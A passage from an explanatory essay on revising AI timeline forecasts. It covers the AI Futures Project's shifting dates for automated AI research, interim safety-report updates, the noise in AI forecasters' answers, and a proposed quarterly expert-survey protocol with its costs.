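where U is the uplift now, U* is the uplift of an automated coder and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months, which give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model, and that would put the date in November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer figure partly in deference to colleagues. A new staff survey could move this estimate by half a year with no change in anyone's general outlook.

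The forecasters tried not to look at the resulting dates while setting their inputs, to avoid choosing inputs that confirmed their existing views. They disclosed one exception, that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model first. They also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier materials had implied an allowance for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Any forecaster who had been allowing for slowdowns would now give an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI.

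On 10 November the group published again in response to METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which found that progress there had roughly doubled in pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

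The group moved its dates for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027 and wrote that it wanted to publish the post quickly, at the risk of some modelling errors. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028, while the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure gave February 2027. The runs that also matched an estimate for May gave a later date. The group looked for why its model had missed the speedup but reached no firm conclusion.

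In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that many forecasters were "fixing their failure to update previously", because the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Mowshowitz also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If the first criticism is right, the forecasters were slow to change their beliefs, and publishing more often could not have prevented that. But it did let them correct the error sooner. An annual series would have kept the August dates until August 2027, by which time, on the group's new view, the event might already have happened.

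The series' dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so critics could reasonably call it unstable. But efficient revisions should sometimes reverse direction, and these reversals count against the idea that the forecasters smooth their revisions. Some of the movement is still noise. Under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked their numbers and withdrew that description, admitting that the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

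### Interim updates between full editions

Large bodies cannot rewrite a long report every quarter. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of evidence by more than 100 experts with the backing of over 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. In October its leaders added short "Key Updates" because they thought the field was changing too quickly for one edition a year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) presents the updates as a way to give policymakers timely evidence without lowering the standards of the full review.

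The International AI Safety Report's first key update, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and risks. Its *Second key update* (2025), on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, and the next full edition followed on 3 February 2026. The report synthesizes research and makes few forecasts, so it offers no revisions to test, but it shows that a body backed by many governments can publish three times in four months.

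Its leaders divided the work by subject, which suits a text whose chapters stand on their own, but numerical forecasts depend on each other. If an interim edition moves the date for automated AI research but leaves the forecasts for employment and electricity demand alone, the set becomes inconsistent, as when economic forecasters revise one quarter but not the annual figure. An interim edition should therefore mark every figure that depends on the changed one as under review, even if the new values will take months to work out.

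### AI forecasters that can answer every day

An AI forecaster is usually a standard AI model inside a program that guides it through a long search for evidence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, found that using one was similar to ordinary use of AI, but slower and more expensive. Still, an AI forecaster can answer the same question every day, which no expert panel will do.

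On short questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as professional forecasters. In the summer 2026 season of Metaculus's comparison, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The margin had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings of people and bots. The team result depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored about 12 points worse than the professionals.

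These contests do not test revision. Metaculus does not require bots to update their answers in its normal tournaments, though it does require continuous updating in its separate Market Pulse contests. The spring season's questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, resolved between January and May. Nobody has scored an AI forecaster on events decades away, and a system trained on years of published AI timelines may just repeat them.

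Daily forecasts also contain noise. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran the same system five times on each question. With one Google model, runs on prediction-market questions typically differed from their average by 9.4 percentage points. If runs on successive days vary independently by the same amount, the forecast will typically jump by about 13 points from one day to the next even when nothing has happened. Averaging five runs a day would cut the jumps to about 6 points.

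Murphy's system reduced the noise further by making the model keep a written summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and revise it after every search. The spread between runs fell to 3 points, so averages of five runs would jump by about 2 points from one forecast to the next. With an OpenAI model, the summary slightly increased the spread, so a publisher would need to test it on the model it uses. In any case, an analyst who ran Nordhaus's regression on raw daily answers would find a negative slope and might mistake the noise for overreaction.

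When a publisher replaces an AI forecaster, it can run the old and new versions on the same day with the same evidence. The difference between their forecasts is then the effect of changing forecasters, apart from noise. A publisher cannot do this with a human panel, because last year's respondents cannot go back to thinking as they did then. The method works only while the developer keeps the old model available.

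### A protocol for a survey on AI

The following design is for a panel of about 300 people who answer ten core questions every quarter and a longer set once a year. The evidence for its rules is uneven, and several of the rules are supported only by argument.

| Rule | Evidence | What remains argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the core questions every quarter | Frequent updaters finished more accurate in the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied | That this holds for distant events |
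| Leave the size of revisions free | The same study's simulations, in which shrinking changes reduced accuracy | That readers can cope with large changes |
| Collect fresh answers before showing old ones | Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, in which people who had written an estimate revised too little | That hiding the old answer removes the pull |
| Run old and new wordings side by side | AI Impacts' random assignment of questions, which gave very different dates | How long one measurement stays valid |
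| Publish a table of causes for each revision | None | The whole rule |
| Name the events that trigger an early edition | One case, the METR report of November 2026 | The thresholds |
| Score every expired forecast | Mandel and Barnes's scoring of Canadian analysts, which showed that it is feasible | That scoring improves later editions |
| Ask about policy separately | Confusion over slowdowns at the AI Futures Project | The whole rule |

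The respondent sees the question and any background data, answers, and writes a sentence on the main reason before the screen shows their previous answer. They can then mark the new answer as a slip, such as typing 2035 instead of 2053, or explain what changed. The headline result uses the new answers with the slips corrected. People will remember some of their old answers, especially after only three months, so this reduces the influence of the last edition without eliminating it.

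A small experiment inside the survey can measure how strongly panellists are pulled toward their old answers. Each quarter, the publisher shows a random half of the panel their previous answers before they respond. If those who see no reminder move their dates four years earlier on average and those who see one move theirs 2.4 years earlier, the reminder has reduced the revision by 40 percent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. With 300 panellists whose individual revisions have a standard deviation of about six years, the difference of 1.6 years would be a little more than twice its standard error. This design gives a rough estimate of λ from one edition, whereas the regression tests need dozens. It doesn't capture any smoothing that people do from memory.

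If a question's wording has to change, the publisher asks some respondents the old version and others the new one in the same edition (a split-sample bridge). The results then go into a table showing the causes of each revision, like this one, which uses invented figures for a survey whose median date moves from 2040 to mid-2036.

| Cause | Change (years) | How the publisher measures it |
|---|---|---|
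| Three months passed without the event | +0.25 | Recalculate the last edition's probabilities, given that the event has not happened |
| Different respondents | −0.5 | Compare everyone with those who answered both times |
| Reworded question | +0.75 | Compare the two halves of the bridge |
| Changed beliefs | −4.0 | Take the remaining change among returning respondents |
| Total | −3.5 | |

The headline figure understates the change in beliefs here, which was four years. If the split between causes depends on the order of calculation, the publisher should print the alternatives. No experiment has tested whether readers understand such a table or trust a series more because of it. The argument for printing one is that without it, the publisher knows the causes of a revision and readers have to guess.

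**Early editions.** Before each edition closes, panellists forecast a handful of indicators for the next quarter, such as the top score on a chosen index or the revenue of the leading AI companies. The publisher issues an early edition if an indicator falls in a range the panel had considered very unlikely. The threshold has to be strict because even a perfectly calibrated panel will sometimes trigger early editions. With five independent indicators and a threshold of 4 percent each, it would do so in about 18 percent of quarters. A threshold of 1 percent would reduce that to 5 percent, or about one early edition in five years. If early editions occur much more often than expected, the panel is probably overconfident.

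The list of events that trigger an unscheduled revision needs to include disappointing events as well as impressive ones. Otherwise the forecasts will be revised immediately after good news but only at the next scheduled update after bad news. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen a serious case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have taken METR's 50 percent time horizon to eight hours by August. The horizon did not reach that level. Its doubling time that year was about 135 days, compared with 210 historically, so progress was only perhaps 50 percent faster than usual. A missed milestone like that rarely makes the news, so a survey team will notice it only if it has written the milestone down.

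An early edition should ask only the core questions, in their existing wording. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's experiments suggest that people tend to react too strongly to weak evidence about distant events, so the publisher should repeat the same questions on the normal date to see how much of any jump in the forecasts remains.

Every edition includes some questions that will resolve within a year, and the publisher fixes the scoring formula before the answers are known. The choice of formula can change the result, as the grading of *AI 2027* shows. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) averaged over categories and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, and taking their median gave 84 percent. All three methods are defensible, so an author with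 a stake in the result should not choose among them after seeing the answers.

The choice of what to count matters as much. The scenario's authors estimated that AI's speedup of software research was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. An article in Second Thoughts argues that the 65 percent figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which do not directly measure what AI can do in the world. One of the authors replied that the revenue of leading laboratories had since exceeded the prediction. By August the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent, partly because it had dropped some expired predictions from the calculation. A repeated score should keep its old predictions, because removing them can raise the score even if the pace has not changed.

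Panellists give one date assuming governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI down, a second date assuming they do, and the chance of a slowdown. If a new law raises that chance from 30 to 60 percent, the overall forecast moves later but both conditional dates stay the same, so readers can see that expectations about technology have not changed.

### What frequent revision costs

Noise is the most serious drawback of a quarterly survey. If each edition draws a new sample and the headline date has a sampling error of two years, the change between two editions has an error of about 2.8 years. A shift in beliefs of one year per quarter will not show in most editions, though an annual comparison would show the four-year change. Surveying the same people again reduces the problem because lasting differences between them cancel out. The publisher should also print the error beside every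 change, and should not write a headline about a change smaller than its error. Unlike smoothing, this keeps the published figure as the panel's best current answer.

Budgets and participants' patience limit the number of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's rate is $2,000 per participant per year, so paying its 339 early participants would cost about $680,000 a year if all of them completed every wave, before prizes and staff. At 44 minutes a wave, each participant would spend nearly nine hours a year on twelve waves, or about three hours on four. The institute's expert completions dropped sharply after the first wave, so a monthly survey may lose the people whose repeated answers justify the expense.

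Tired panellists may also keep answering without thinking, and repeated forecasts can be a sign of this. In the tournament, about 19 percent of the average forecaster's entries repeated the previous forecast, and people who did so often were less accurate. If the share of unchanged answers in a panel rises from edition to edition while the news does not slow down, the publisher should shorten the survey or rest part of the panel. Some panellists will repeat a forecast because they still believe it, so the measure works better for the panel as a whole than for individuals.

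Officials have a different objection, that policy cannot follow a date that moves every three months. Hurricane forecasters have the same worry about tracks that swing back and forth. But some readers need more stability than others. A ministry planning a ten-year programme can average the last four quarterly editions. If the published date moves one year per quarter, that average will be a year and a half behind the latest figure, and the ministry will know that. Someone watching for an emergency can use the latest figure. When the publisher smooths the series, both readers receive the same delayed number, and neither can recover the unsmoothed one without knowing the smoothing parameter λ.

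For decisions that are hard to reverse, a ministry might wait until two editions in a row cross a threshold it has set in advance. This adds a delay of three months if editions are quarterly and a year if they are annual. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan for AI should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. Officials who plan this way need the whole range of dates that forecasters consider plausible, and a revision of the median from 2029 to 2028 may leave most of their plan unchanged.
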